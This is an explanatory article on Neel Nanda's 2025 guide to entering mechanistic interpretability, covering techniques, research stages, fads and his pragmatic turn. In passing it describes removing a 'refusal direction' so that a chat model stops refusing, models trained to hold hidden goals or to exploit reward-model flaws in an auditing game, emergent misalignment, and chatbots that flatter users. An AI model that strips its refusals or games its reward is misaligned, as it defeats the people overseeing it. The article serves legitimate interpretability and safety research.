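# Neel Nanda's "How To Become A Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher" (2025)

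## What is the guide, and how does it differ from the ones it replaced?

In mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research, people try to understand neural networks by looking inside them. Training a language model produces billions of numbers that together let it do useful things, such as answer questions in English, but doesn't show how they work. In September 2025 Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, published a long guide for people who want to enter the field, "How To Become A Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher". He posted it on LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism Forum. It replaced several introductions he had written in 2022 and early 2023, when he defined the field more narrowly.

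### What goes on inside a transformer

Nearly all of these models are transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from a token's vector and adds the result back to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Within a layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, while a small conventional network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) works on each token separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into a probability for every token that could come next.

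A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and they stay the same for every prompt. Its activations, which include the residual stream, are the intermediate numbers it computes for a particular input. Most mechanistic interpretability techniques either read activations or change them and observe the effect on the output.

A linear probe reads a model's activations without changing them. The researcher labels a few hundred sentences, say as true or false, records the activations on each, and trains a simple classifier to predict the label from the activations. If the classifier works on new sentences, the activations contain the information in an easily readable form, but the model may not use it.

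Activation patching tests whether a model uses a component's activations to produce its answer. Nanda (2024), in *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2*, illustrates it by asking where a model stores the fact that Michael Jordan plays basketball. Deleting parts of the model until it stops outputting "basketball" is a poor test, because the deleted part may have held more general information, such as that the sentence is about sport or is in English. Instead, the researcher runs two nearly identical prompts, "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" and "Babe Ruth plays the sport of", and copies activations from one athlete's name into the run on the other, which keeps everything the prompts share constant. If copying one component's activations changes the sport in the answer, that component was carrying the fact.

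A steering vector changes a model's behaviour less precisely. The researcher averages the model's activations on each of two contrasting sets of prompts, subtracts the second average from the first, and adds the difference to the residual stream while the model generates text. The output then tends to become more like the first set.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) address a problem called superposition. Models seem to store more concepts than their vectors have dimensions, so a single number in a vector usually helps represent many unrelated concepts. An SAE is a second, much simpler network with one hidden layer, trained to reconstruct the first model's activations while using few hidden units at once. The training doesn't directly select for units that people can understand, but researchers hope that sparse units will match concepts, and they often do. In the best-known demonstration, Anthropic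 amplified a unit for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its Claude models, and the model kept bringing up the bridge. Nanda warns in the same reading list against assuming that steering requires an SAE, since simpler methods, even a well-chosen prompt, may work as well.

### Nanda and the 2025 guide

Nanda's *About Me* describes a fairly quick route into the field. He finished a mathematics degree at Cambridge in 2020, spent a year on internships that included AI safety research, and worked at Anthropic under Chris Olah, one of the field's founders. He then did independent research before joining DeepMind. He has no PhD. He also wrote TransformerLens, a software library for inspecting and editing the activations of GPT-style models, and the earlier guides rely on it heavily. He wrote those guides while he was independent. Towards the end of that period, Daniel Filan asked him on the podcast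 AXRP (2023) what the point of the work was. Nanda answered first that it was fun, and then that programs at least as intelligent as people were on the way. The 2025 guide gives both reasons, but it puts safety first and mentions the fun in brackets.

The guide assumes little more than basic Python and some familiarity with machine learning. Nanda also intends it for researchers from other fields, who should expect to relearn some of their instincts. He calls the text "deliberately highly opinionated", and explains that by a mistake he means something he often sees people do and thinks serves them badly. Its central rule is to learn the bare minimum as fast as possible and everything else by doing research. The guide applies this rule in three stages. The first is at most a month on the basics. The second is two to four weeks of throwaway projects, each lasting one to five days. The third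 is larger projects in sprints of one or two weeks, where the default after each sprint is to drop the project and start another.

The guide is still marked "Last updated Sept 2 2025", but Nanda has edited it since. One edit concerned a December deadline for applications to MATS, the programme through which he mentors new researchers. More importantly, he added a note dated 1 December 2025 directing readers to newer posts on his "much more pragmatic approach". The same day, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the DeepMind team had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering over the previous year.

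### The earlier guides

*Mechanistic Interpretability*, an index of posts on Nanda's website, gives the dates of three of them. The first, "A Barebones Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability Prerequisites", is dated 24 October 2022. Nanda and Jess Smith wrote it for people who felt intimidated and who, in the authors' view, wildly overestimated the prerequisites. The list is short: enough linear algebra to think of a matrix as a map between vector spaces, basic probability, the chain rule, Python, and the PyTorch library, with linear regression on a rented or free graphics processor as a practice task. The guide emphasizes transformers most. Nanda and Smith think a reader who can fill in a template notebook to produce a working copy of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, has basically understood the architecture.

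"Concrete Steps to Get Started in Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability" followed on Christmas Day. It was the main guide of the old set and had four steps for learning the fundamentals, each with a test of completion. For general machine learning, the reader writes and trains a small network that recognises handwritten digits. For transformers, the reader again writes GPT-2 without copying and pasting. For tooling, the reader works through a TransformerLens tutorial and should understand 80% of the solutions. The optional fourth step is to read Nanda's long glossary of the field and follow the gist.

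Nanda published a version for people with a single weekend, *Mechanistic Interpretability Quickstart Guide*, on 31 January 2023. He wrote it for a hackathon run by Apart Research and cut the preparation to watching an hour-long video and skimming a demonstration notebook. Participants then pick a problem and look things up when they get stuck.

The problems were to come from *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2022), a sequence of posts in which Nanda sorted open questions into nine areas, from tiny language models to image classifiers and game-playing agents. He graded each problem from A to D. An A problem might take a beginner a few days to two weeks, a B problem at least several weeks, and a C problem could fill an internship of two or three months. D problems were ambitious ideas that still needed scoping. One typical problem is to find out whether a one-layer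 transformer that adds five-digit numbers uses anything like the Fourier-based method that researchers had already found in a model doing modular addition.

Nanda introduces the 2025 text as "my updated guide", and that phrase and the overlap in purpose are the main reasons to call it a replacement. There is less evidence in the older pages. The notice at the top of the Barebones Guide recommends "Concrete Steps" as a better place to start, which sends newcomers to advice from 2022. The open-problems sequence has carried a warning since 19 July 2024 that it is out of date and no longer a reliable source of problems, but that warning predates the new guide by more than a year.

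### Time, structure and projects

"Concrete Steps" set no timetable. When a reader asked for one in the comments, Nanda guessed 10 to 40 hours for the machine learning prerequisites, 10 to 20 for the transformer, 10 to 20 for tooling and 5 to 20 for concepts, a total of 35 to 100 hours. He was extremely unsure of these figures and preferred to keep them out of the post because someone who needs 60 hours for a supposed 20-hour task may feel bad about it. The 2025 guide allows a month at most, which Nanda puts at around 200 working hours, so newcomers nominally get more time for the basics. They also have more to learn, such as SAEs, renting cloud hardware, and calling commercial models from code. The bigger change is that readers now move on when the month is up, and Nanda tells them not to expect to feel finished, whereas in 2022 they moved on when they passed the test.

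Nanda used to offer three paths after the fundamentals, in no particular order: build on a paper, work on an open problem, or read around the field. He suggested that anyone stuck for several weeks spend a few days on another path. The 2025 guide puts its stages in order, and reading is no longer a separate path. But the throwaway projects that Nanda now asks everyone to do are close to an earlier tip in "Concrete Steps", which was to choose five favourite problems, spend a day or two on each and keep the best.

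The guide replaces the catalogue of 200 problems with seven suggested starter projects, most of them built around a recent paper or a publicly available model. A short list is easier to keep current, and the history of the long one suggests why Nanda would want that. When he disowned *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* in July 2024, his main example of what it lacked was sparse autoencoders. At about that time, he ranked them in his 2024 reading list among the most promising tools in the field. Fourteen months later, the new guide described incremental work on them as the tail end of a fad. The guide also lists small models trained on arithmetic-like tasks, one of the old catalogue's nine areas, as a past fad.

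### Models, AI assistants and careers

"Concrete Steps" recommended studying small models, from a one-layer transformer up to about 2 billion parameters. It treated GPT-J, with 6 billion, or LLaMA, with 7 billion, as the largest reasonable choice and called anything bigger "completely not worth the effort". (LLaMA came out in February 2023, so Nanda must have revised that line after publication.) The new guide still uses GPT-2 Small for practice, but its default for research is Qwen3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba that can write out their reasoning before they answer. A library called nnsight also lets outsiders run some experiments on a hosted model with 405 billion parameters. The advice changed partly because tooling has improved and partly because Nanda now wants newcomers to study behaviour that small models don't have, such as long chains of reasoning.

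The older guides barely mention AI assistants, apart from a remark in "Concrete Steps" that ChatGPT or Copilot can help with one plotting library. A reader of the Barebones Guide went further and posted a mostly ChatGPT-written explanation of all its mathematical concepts in the comments. In the 2025 guide, Nanda tells newcomers to use language models at every stage, as tutors, search engines, critics and programmers. He thinks anyone who writes research code without them is making a mistake. He makes an exception for the coding tutorials, where he wants people to write the code themselves because that is the exercise's only purpose. He expected this part of the guide to go out of date quickly.

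The 2025 guide is the first to cover careers. The closest the older material came was a few lines in the open-problems introduction on finding collaborators, which included the sensible suggestion to write to junior researchers. The 2025 guide expands on that suggestion in a part that also covers employers, grants, what hiring managers look for and whether to do a PhD. In early 2023 Nanda was writing for people who might enjoy a weekend with a small model. He now writes for people who want to become researchers, and a good share of the guide is about how to get paid to do research.

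### What stayed the same

Much of the approach is unchanged. In 2022 Nanda wanted learners to spend at least a third of their time writing code and playing with models, and in 2025 he warns academics in particular against reading for months before their first experiment. In both guides he has readers build a transformer from scratch and work through tutorials by Callum McDougall, tells beginners to pick something that looks easy, and apologises for linking so often to his own work.

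The advice on self-deception has also changed little. "Concrete Steps" describes the most common error of junior researchers as giving an elaborate explanation for something that has a simple one, and recommends making small edits to the prompt to see which break the behaviour. The new guide goes further, advising researchers to treat every result as false until they have tried hard to refute it, and to be especially suspicious of exciting results. The reading advice has changed in emphasis. Nanda used to recommend understanding a few papers deeply over skimming many, but he now recommends both, with a language model doing much of the skimming.

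### A wider definition of the field

In the quickstart, Nanda defined mechanistic interpretability as the study of reverse-engineering neural networks, and compared it to recovering a program's source code from the compiled file a computer runs. By that definition, success means finding the network's algorithm. The 2025 guide defines "interpretability" as the study of understanding models and "mechanistic" as using their internals (weights and activations), so the field includes any approach that does both.

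Nanda's definition of mechanistic interpretability excludes two related activities. Black-box interpretability tries to understand a model using only its inputs, outputs and written reasoning. Work on what Nanda calls "model internals" uses the inside of the model for a purpose other than understanding, such as shaping behaviour with steering vectors. He has no objection to either, and tells readers to use black-box methods whenever they are the right tool. He roughly estimates that 99% of machine learning neither looks inside models nor tries to explain them, and he presents the definition as a way to notice what that work leaves undone.

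The new definition admits more modest results. A linear probe that detects deception recovers no algorithm, so it was at best a step towards one under the old definition, but it can now count as a finished piece of work. This follows a change in Nanda's aims. MATS's *Neel Nanda*, a profile of him as a mentor, dates his growing pessimism about ambitious interpretability to the middle of 2024, and Wiblin (2025), introducing an interview recorded in July 2025, describes the same shift away from hopes of full reverse engineering. Nanda still uses the older language on his website, where he says his team's job is to reverse engineer the algorithms and structures that a trained network has learned.

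Nanda offers this as a working definition and says the field has no consensus. He points readers who want another view to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 review by many of the field's researchers. It keeps closer to the original idea and gives the aim as understanding "the computational mechanisms underlying neural networks' capabilities" to achieve concrete scientific and engineering goals. A commenter on the guide said older texts had left the impression that "mechanistic" required a causal explanation, so that finding a direction in the activations was not enough without showing that changing it changed the behaviour. Nanda replied that the meaning had drifted somewhat. He now treats whether work uses a model's internals and how rigorous its evidence is as separate questions, cares a lot about both, and regards causal experiments as one powerful form of rigour.

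## What does the guide tell a newcomer to do at each stage?

Nanda keeps the first stage short because he thinks newcomers will notice what they don't know once they have a project, and will then have a reason to learn it. So a lot of his advice for the first month is about what to skip.

### Stage 1: a month of basics

Linear algebra is the only mathematics Nanda marks as essential. He wants readers to think fluently in vectors and matrices, and suggests they check that they understand what a change of basis does, how low-rank and full-rank matrices differ, and why singular value decomposition (splitting any matrix into rotations and a stretch along separate axes) works. Some probability, information theory, optimisation and vector calculus also help. He advises against studying any other mathematics, except for fun.

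Readers then code a small transformer from scratch and learn to rent a graphics processor, because free services such as Google Colab soon become too limiting. Four techniques are essential: activation patching, linear probes, using an SAE that someone else has trained, and finding maximum activating examples (the texts that make a particular unit respond most strongly). A reader knows a technique well enough when they can code it for GPT-2 Small, with as much help as they like, and explain its core correctly to a friend. Steering vectors are optional, as is direct logit attribution, which measures how far each component pushes the model towards a particular next token.

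Most of the practice comes from Callum McDougall's coding tutorials for ARENA, an AI safety training programme. There are far too many to finish, so Nanda marks the first three parts of the introductory interpretability chapter as essential, recommends the chapter on activation patching, and considers the one on SAEs worthwhile if readers skim or skip its first part. Newcomers also need to get comfortable with one library, either TransformerLens for models up to about 9 billion parameters or nnsight for larger ones.

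The guide tells newcomers to skim summaries and abstracts to find out what research exists, but to read at least one paper carefully from start to finish, summarize it in writing, and be able to explain the problem it was meant to solve.

A recent graduate asked in the comments how long to spend on a "stage 0" of choosing between areas of AI safety before learning the basics of one. Nanda replied that trying the basics is one of the best ways to choose. Many applicants to his MATS stream spend a weekend on a small project, and he expects them to learn more from this about whether they like the work than they would from a lot of reading. He made an exception for people whose main concern is which area would do the most good, since trying an area helps less with that.

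### A worked exercise: making a model happier

One of the Stage 1 exercises uses several of these skills together. The reader has a language model write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, runs GPT-2 Small on all of them, and records the residual stream at the middle layer. The steering vector is the difference between the two averages:

v = mean(happy activations) − mean(sad activations)

While GPT-2 writes its responses to some new prompts, the reader adds a multiple of v to each activation h:

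h′ = h + αv

A second language model then rates how happy the responses are, and the ratings should go up.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the residual stream had two dimensions instead of GPT-2 Small's 768, and the activations averaged (3, 1) on the happy prompts and (1, 2) on the sad ones. Then v = (2, −1). An activation of (1, 1) moves to (2, 0.5) when α is 0.5, to (3, 0) when α is 1, and to (21, −9) when α is 10. The last is far from the activations on either set of prompts, and a model pushed that far often produces nonsense. Too small an α may have no visible effect, so Nanda warns readers to try many values.

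He also tells them to leave out the first token of each prompt. Attention heads often attend to it when no other token has relevant information, and its activations can be abnormally large. In the toy example, suppose the first token's activation is (100, 0) in every prompt, and that the happy prompts are five tokens long and the sad ones ten. Averaging over all tokens then gives (22.4, 0.8) for happy and (10.9, 1.8) for sad, so v becomes (11.5, −1), mostly because the happy prompts are shorter.

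Higher ratings are enough for an exercise, but they wouldn't meet Nanda's standards for Stage 3. There he says a steering vector has to beat changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. He also mentions RMU, a method for making models unlearn things. Its inventors believed it relied on a meaningful steering vector, but follow-up work found that a random vector worked just as well, because the vector only had to be large enough to break the model. A random vector of the same length as v would be an easy control for the happiness exercise too.

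### The phases of research, and which skills to learn first

Between the first two stages, Nanda explains what he thinks research consists of. He condenses this part from four posts he published in April and May 2025. In the first, Nanda (2025), in *How I Think About My Research Process*, divides a project into four phases:

- **Ideation:** choosing a problem.
- **Exploration:** getting to know the problem through many quick experiments, often without a hypothesis.
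- **Understanding:** testing a specific hypothesis until the researcher is convinced that it is true or false.
- **Distillation:** reducing the findings to a few claims, collecting evidence that would persuade a sceptic, and writing them up.

A project might start from a vague question, such as how chat training changes a model. After some exploration, this could become the hypothesis that chat models store a summary of the user's prompt at the marker that ends the user's turn. Nanda thinks junior researchers often get stuck early on because they believe they should already be testing something and feel bad about having no plan. In his experience, working out what is going on often takes more than half of a project.

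The guide also sorts the skills involved by how soon a researcher finds out whether they did well.

| Time to feedback | Skills |
|---|---|
| Minutes to hours | Writing, running and debugging experiments; interpreting a single result |
| Days | Understanding the field's concepts; exploring without getting stuck; writing up results |
| Weeks | Choosing the next experiment; knowing when to switch projects; recognising bad ideas without trying them |
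| Months | Coming up with good ideas |

Nanda tells newcomers to learn these roughly from the top down. In the *My Research Process* post on research taste, he compares a researcher's intuition to a badly initialised neural network that needs a lot of training data. Someone who runs five experiments a day gets about a hundred results in a working month, while someone whose projects take three months finds out whether an idea was good only four times a year. Until they have more experience, he says, newcomers should "cheat" by extending a published paper or taking an idea from a mentor.

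For Nanda, taste includes choosing problems, sensing which odd result deserves a closer look, and sensing which experiment would settle a question. He warns that people usually become confident in their ideas long before the ideas are reliable, but this doesn't worry him much, because watching a favourite idea fail is good training. To get feedback faster, he suggests that a mentee predict what the mentor will say before each meeting and ask about any surprises. Someone without a mentor can read a paper's introduction, guess the methods and results, and then read on to check, though Nanda acknowledges that published papers are a biased sample.

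A reader of the *My Research Process* post on mindsets said they had become passable at distillation first, then understanding, then exploration, and finally ideation. This order fits the guide on ideas but not on writing, which Nanda postpones until Stage 3. Few throwaway projects produce anything worth writing up, which is a more likely reason for the delay than slow feedback, and he doesn't object to writing up one that does. Slow feedback can't be the whole reason, since he lists writing up results among the skills with feedback in days.

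### Stage 2: throwaway projects

The guide tells newcomers to spend two to four weeks on projects of one to five days each. Nanda says they don't need to worry about novelty or about finding the best project, which they won't find anyway.

One starter project Nanda suggests is to repeat part of *Refusal Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, a paper he co-authored. The researchers found a direction in the activations that controls whether a chat model refuses a request, and removing it from the weights made the model stop refusing. Trying this on a new model is easy because the newcomer can reuse the same data, but trying it on a concept other than refusal is harder. Another project is to rebuild the linear probes for true and false statements from *Geometry of Truth* on a newer model, then look for settings where they fail. A third, more open-ended project uses "taboo" models that Bartosz Cywiński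 and colleagues trained to each have a secret word, which the newcomer tries to find using as many methods as possible.

The first two projects start from a known result and mainly give practice in understanding, while the one on taboo models mainly gives practice in exploration. Nanda wants everyone to do some exploratory projects because newcomers are less used to them.

During exploration, the aim is to learn as much as possible per hour. Nanda suggests making a new plot every few minutes if the experiments are fast enough, and pausing to consider alternatives before any experiment that takes more than half an hour. Someone who has learned nothing in two hours should change approach, and after two or three dead ends they can pick another problem. For people who feel stuck, he recommends reading the model's outputs, changing the prompt, or setting a five-minute timer and listing things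 they are curious about.

The guide tells newcomers who have a hypothesis to spend five minutes listing ways it could be false, then design experiments to test the best objections. Nanda admits he doesn't know how to teach experiment design except through experience. After each project, newcomers should do a post-mortem of at least an hour on what worked, what didn't and what to do differently.

He also tells beginners to avoid projects that need a lot of computing power. A commenter agreed that large training runs are slow and expensive for people who don't know what they are doing, but pointed out that working with several GPUs at once teaches skills that companies want. Nanda partly concedes this in a footnote, saying that the curriculum prepares people for independent research and that most industry labs expect much stronger engineering skills.

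### Stage 3: sprints, with stopping as the default

Newcomers move to larger projects gradually. At this stage, the guide has them work in sprints of one or two weeks, spend an hour or two on a post-mortem after each, and then switch to something else unless the project looks truly promising. Most people instead continue unless something has clearly gone wrong. Nanda's rule makes sense if a beginner's first ideas are usually poor, because then stopping early rarely loses much, but it will sometimes end a good project that started slowly.

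In the *My Research Process* post on mindsets, Nanda also warns that people who switch all the time learn nothing, and says some readers need this warning more than advice on letting go. The limits are also looser in Stage 3, where he suggests trying a different approach after five hours without learning anything new, and seriously considering a different project after two days.

Newcomers also start practising how to come up with research ideas. Nanda tells them to spend at least an hour writing down 20 or more ideas, score each out of ten, and compare scores with a mentor if they have one. For the best few, they ask themselves what success would look like and how surprised they would be if they found nothing after a month's work.

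A reader asked how a beginner can tell whether a question is new or would only confirm something obvious. Nanda answered that this takes research taste, and that beginners should not care and should concentrate on learning to do anything at all. This advice suits Stage 2. He expects more by Stage 3, and calls accidentally repeating earlier work a common mistake that is harder to excuse now that AI can search the literature.

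Much of the rest of Stage 3 is about how researchers fool themselves and their readers. Nanda asks for three safeguards in particular:

- **Baselines.** A new method has to beat the alternatives people would otherwise use. In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* (2025), Nanda adds that researchers tend to tune their own method carefully and the boring alternative hardly at all, so the comparison is only fair if they put real effort into both.
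- **Ablations.** If a method makes changes A, B and C to standard practice, the researcher removes one at a time to see which of them matter.
- **Random examples.** Researchers like to show the cases that look best, so a paper should also include some chosen at random, at least in an appendix.

Nanda also wants researchers to keep track of which predictions they made before seeing the results. This has limits, as he found in his own work. He used representation theory, a branch of algebra, to predict the algorithm that small networks would learn, and the evidence seemed to confirm his prediction. He now says that follow-up work found a different explanation, which also involved representation theory.

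### Are exciting results more likely to be false?

Nanda argues that a result being exciting is evidence against it, because most true results are dull and a fair number of false ones are exciting.

As a made-up example, suppose 10 of 100 results are true, and that 10% of the true results and 20% of the false ones look exciting. Then 1 true result and 18 false ones look exciting, so only about 5% of the exciting results are true, compared with 10% of all results.

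The conclusion depends on false results looking exciting more often than true ones do. If we swap the two rates, 2 true results and 9 false ones look exciting, so 18% of exciting results are true, and an exciting result is more likely than average to be true. Nanda's assumption is plausible, since a bug can produce an effect of any size and real effects are often modest, but he gives no figures for either rate. The practical advice depends on this assumption less than the slogan does. Even with the rates swapped, most exciting results in this example are false, because most results are false.

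One check isn't enough. Suppose a check passes every true result and catches 90% of the false ones. Of the original 19 exciting results, the 1 true result and an average of 1.8 false ones would pass, so a result that passes has only a 36% chance of being true. A second check whose errors are independent of the first's raises this to about 85%. Two similar experiments will often share a flaw, which is a good reason to look for different kinds of evidence, as Nanda advises in *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*.

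In the *My Research Process* post on mindsets, Nanda estimates that at least half of papers are basically useless because their authors weren't sceptical enough. This is a personal impression. He is also sure that at least one paper he co-authored in the past year or two is substantially false. He cites Gordon and colleagues (2021), who looked at 103 attempts to repeat published psychology findings. Findings with a p-value of 0.005 or less held up 74% of the time, and those between 0.005 and 0.05 only 28% of the time. (A p-value is the chance of getting data at least this extreme if there were no real effect.) Nanda suggests demanding p < 0.001 in exploratory work, but he notes that machine learning researchers seldom run such tests, so the psychology figures are only a rough guide.

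### Writing it up

Nanda expects readers to remember only a few sentences of any paper, so he wants the researcher to decide which ones. A paper should make one to three specific claims that belong together. His own paper on grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to generalise long after memorising its training examples, made two. It claimed that he and his co-authors had fully reverse-engineered a tiny transformer trained on modular addition, and that the mechanism they found forms gradually, well before the sudden improvement.

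For writing up a project, Nanda recommends listing the claims as bullet points, then outlining the introduction and the whole paper before writing any prose, and getting feedback at each step. He suggests, half-jokingly, spending equal time on the abstract, the introduction, the figures, and everything else combined, because far more people read the abstract than the appendix. He also recommends starting the write-up about a month before a conference deadline, because people often discover missing experiments, or what their project was really about, only when they write it up.

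The guide encourages people to publish, even if only as a blog post, because unread research helps nobody and public work is a newcomer's best credential. Nanda cares less about peer review. He advises his mentees to spend most of a project doing the best science they can, then make the paper appealing to reviewers at the end. If that makes the paper noticeably worse, they can undo the changes before posting it online.

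### How to use AI assistants

Nanda's main advice on AI assistants is to give them the relevant material, such as the paper or the library's source code, because this makes them much more useful. He also tells readers to explain each new idea to the model in their own words and ask it to point out any mistakes.

Language models tend to flatter users, so Nanda suggests pretending that someone else wrote the text. A newcomer might say that a friend wants brutally honest feedback, or that they saw the claim somewhere and it looked wrong. The model can then please the user by being critical, but it may invent flaws for the same reason. Nanda also doubts that the trick works well for finding flaws in research arguments. To catch invented facts, he recommends asking several models and trusting the points on which they agree. This is sensible, although models trained on similar text may make the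 same mistakes.

The guide tells readers to write the code for the ARENA exercises themselves, though they can use a chatbot as a tutor. In research, if an AI assistant wrote most of the code for a key experiment, Nanda recommends rewriting it by hand before publication in case it contains a bug. He also tells readers not to have a model write their papers, but he credits Gemini 2.5 Pro as his "co-author" on *How I Think About My Research Process*, after giving it about 200,000 tokens of his old posts and a long voice memo.

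The guide's product recommendations are now out of date, as Nanda predicted. In September 2025 he named Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 Thinking as good choices, and their developers have all released newer models since. He preferred the code editor Cursor to Claude Code because Cursor made the AI's code easier to read, and a newcomer can still use that criterion to choose a tool.

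## Which research does the guide recommend, and has the field moved that way?

Nanda leaves his opinions on what is worth studying until after the throwaway projects of Stage 2. He then warns that mechanistic interpretability has fads. A topic becomes very popular for a year or so, researchers make some progress and find many limitations, and the field moves on. Newcomers who catch up by reading older papers may not realise this.

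### Three fads

One fad was interpreting small networks trained on algorithmic tasks, as Nanda did in his grokking paper. He thinks we now basically know that such networks are sometimes interpretable. He doubts that more specific findings will carry over to real models, because the networks are so artificial.

Another was finding circuits by intervening on a model's components. The best-known example, usually called the IOI paper, studies how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The researchers found a small set of attention heads that together produce "Mary". Nanda complains that there wasn't really a next step. Heads and layers often have no single clear meaning, so a diagram of them explains less than it seems to, and the truth was often more complicated than the first account. He still wants newcomers to learn activation patching,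 and he thinks a new circuit paper can be worthwhile if it uses the circuit to show something deeper and less obvious about the model.

The third fad, which he expects most people to dispute, is incremental research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). He means papers that slightly improve the architecture, show that SAEs can be applied to something, or test how they do on some task, including some of his own papers. Such work made sense while SAEs looked as if they might transform the field, but he thinks that time has passed. He makes exceptions for substantially different ways of breaking activations into parts, fixes to conceptual problems with SAEs, and projects that use an SAE as one tool among several. He particularly recommends SAEs to people who don't know what they are looking for.

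Nanda describes all this as nudges, and tells readers who believe in one of these directions to go ahead because he may be wrong.

### What he recommends instead

Most of the work Nanda recommends gives researchers a way to check whether they have understood anything. He wants them to try interpretability on downstream tasks, which are practical problems where it must beat other methods or do something they can't. The best success so far is the linear probe, which takes little compute and can monitor a chatbot for users trying to make, say, bioweapons. Nanda is pleased that interpretability is useful here but finds it "kind of embarrassing" that the technique is a decade old.

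Model organisms make more of these tests possible. It is hard to evaluate a lie detector if nobody knows when the model is lying, so researchers train a model to have a known false belief or hidden goal. They can do this by training it on many generated fictional documents in which a false claim is true. Nanda also suggests studying odd, unintended behaviour. In emergent misalignment, for example, a model trained on a narrow bad task such as writing insecure code starts behaving badly in general. Wang and colleagues traced this to SAE units associated with movie villains.

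He recommends attribution graphs for studying circuits. The researcher trains transcoders, which resemble SAEs but imitate an MLP layer's computation instead of reconstructing its activations, then traces how their units affect one another and the output on a particular prompt. These units tend to have clearer meanings than attention heads. He is also excited about automated interpretability, in which language models run the investigation, because agents can now solve some of the hidden-goal puzzles described below.

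Nanda thinks the field neglects reasoning models. Most techniques study a single forward pass, the computation that produces one token. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, choosing each partly at random, so the cause of its answer may be a sentence it wrote much earlier. One black-box method is to delete that sentence, have the model continue from that point many times, and see whether the answers change.

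### The auditing game

Nanda's favourite example of a downstream task comes from Marks, Treutlein and colleagues' *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They taught a model about flaws in reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of those flaws. Four teams who knew nothing about this had to find out what was wrong with the model. Three succeeded, using SAEs, behavioural tests and searches of the training data.

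Nanda writes that interpretability teams came first and third and a black-box team second, and calls the result "a bit ambiguous". He leaves out the fourth team, which could only query the model, and which failed. The other three teams also had the model's weights and training data, so the second-place team was black-box only in the sense that it didn't rely on the model's internals. The game is therefore at least as much evidence about the value of training data as about the value of interpretability.

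Later work also supports this reading. When the researchers compared techniques, plain semantic search (looking for training documents by meaning) turned out to be a good baseline. Nanda and his co-authors acknowledge in a footnote to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that a small fraction of the documents were obviously suspicious, so some solutions amounted to a fancy search. They doubt this would work on a real hidden goal, but they still think highly of the experiment. The test is well designed, but one game with four teams is too little evidence to rank the methods.

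### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

The case against SAEs is better supported. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, a DeepMind group that included Nanda, published negative results on using SAEs to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. They trained classifiers on some prompts and tested them on different kinds, such as jailbreaks, which try to trick a model into ignoring its rules. They had expected SAEs to help because a classifier built from a few meaningful units should be less likely to pick up accidental features of the training data.

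Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A classifier using a single SAE unit couldn't fit the training data. One using about 20 units could, and it also did well on new prompts of the same kind, but it was clearly worse than the linear probes on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. Smith and colleagues decided to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority because of this and similar work.

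Some of that work appeared in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025), another paper Nanda co-authored. The researchers compared SAE probes with other probes under difficult conditions: little data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. SAE probes won on some individual datasets, but adding them to the available methods gave no consistent improvement. SAEs also seemed good at finding spurious correlations and poor-quality data, but the researchers then got similar results with simpler methods. In a follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they say they were repeatedly misled by promising results, and that the SAEs' advantage disappeared each time they tried hard to find a strong baseline.

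These experiments test SAEs on concepts that the researcher already knows to look for and has labelled examples of. They provide little evidence about exploration, where SAEs have had some successes. In one project that Nanda supervised, students studying why models make things up came across units that respond to whether the model can recall facts about a person or thing. Changing these units made the model invent answers or refuse easy questions. No one had been looking for such units, so there was no labelled dataset for finding them. The guide's exception for exploratory work is therefore consistent with the evidence.

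### Is complete reverse engineering doomed?

Beyond criticising SAEs, Nanda considers the dream of reverse-engineering a whole model into something people can understand "basically doomed". He thinks models have some readable high-level structure that drives their important actions, plus a very long tail of ever more niche rules of thumb. Researchers can mostly ignore the tail if they want useful tools, but not if they want guarantees or want to say that they have understood most of a model. According to the introduction to Wiblin's interview, he hopes instead for something like picking up 90% of the concepts a model is using 90% of the time, and relying on other safety techniques for the rest.

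*A Pragmatic Vision* lists several obstacles. SAEs reconstruct activations with a significant error that shows no sign of going away, and larger SAEs keep finding new concepts in what smaller ones missed. If a researcher disables one component of a model, others may compensate, which makes the disabled component's role hard to measure. A modern agent's behaviour also depends on long conversations, random sampling and tool outputs, so the algorithm to be explained is much larger than a single forward pass.

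This is good evidence that complete reverse engineering is far away. The stronger conclusion also requires showing that the long tail comes from the models rather than the tools. One way to do this would be to break a network down using several very different methods and find that each leaves about the same amount of its behaviour unexplained. Even then, AI agents could perhaps catalogue millions of rules if each one is simple, so the argument also needs evidence that the rules are hard to understand or interact in ways that nobody could follow. Nanda presents his view as an interpretation of the research so far, and he and his co-authors say they can't rule out that ambitious work would succeed with more time and investment.

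It may also be unsafe to ignore the small share of behaviour that an explanation gets wrong. An explanation that correctly predicts 99% of a model's tokens is still wrong about ten times in a thousand-token answer. Whether those errors matter depends on which tokens they affect, and safety researchers often care most about rare behaviour.

### A pragmatic vision

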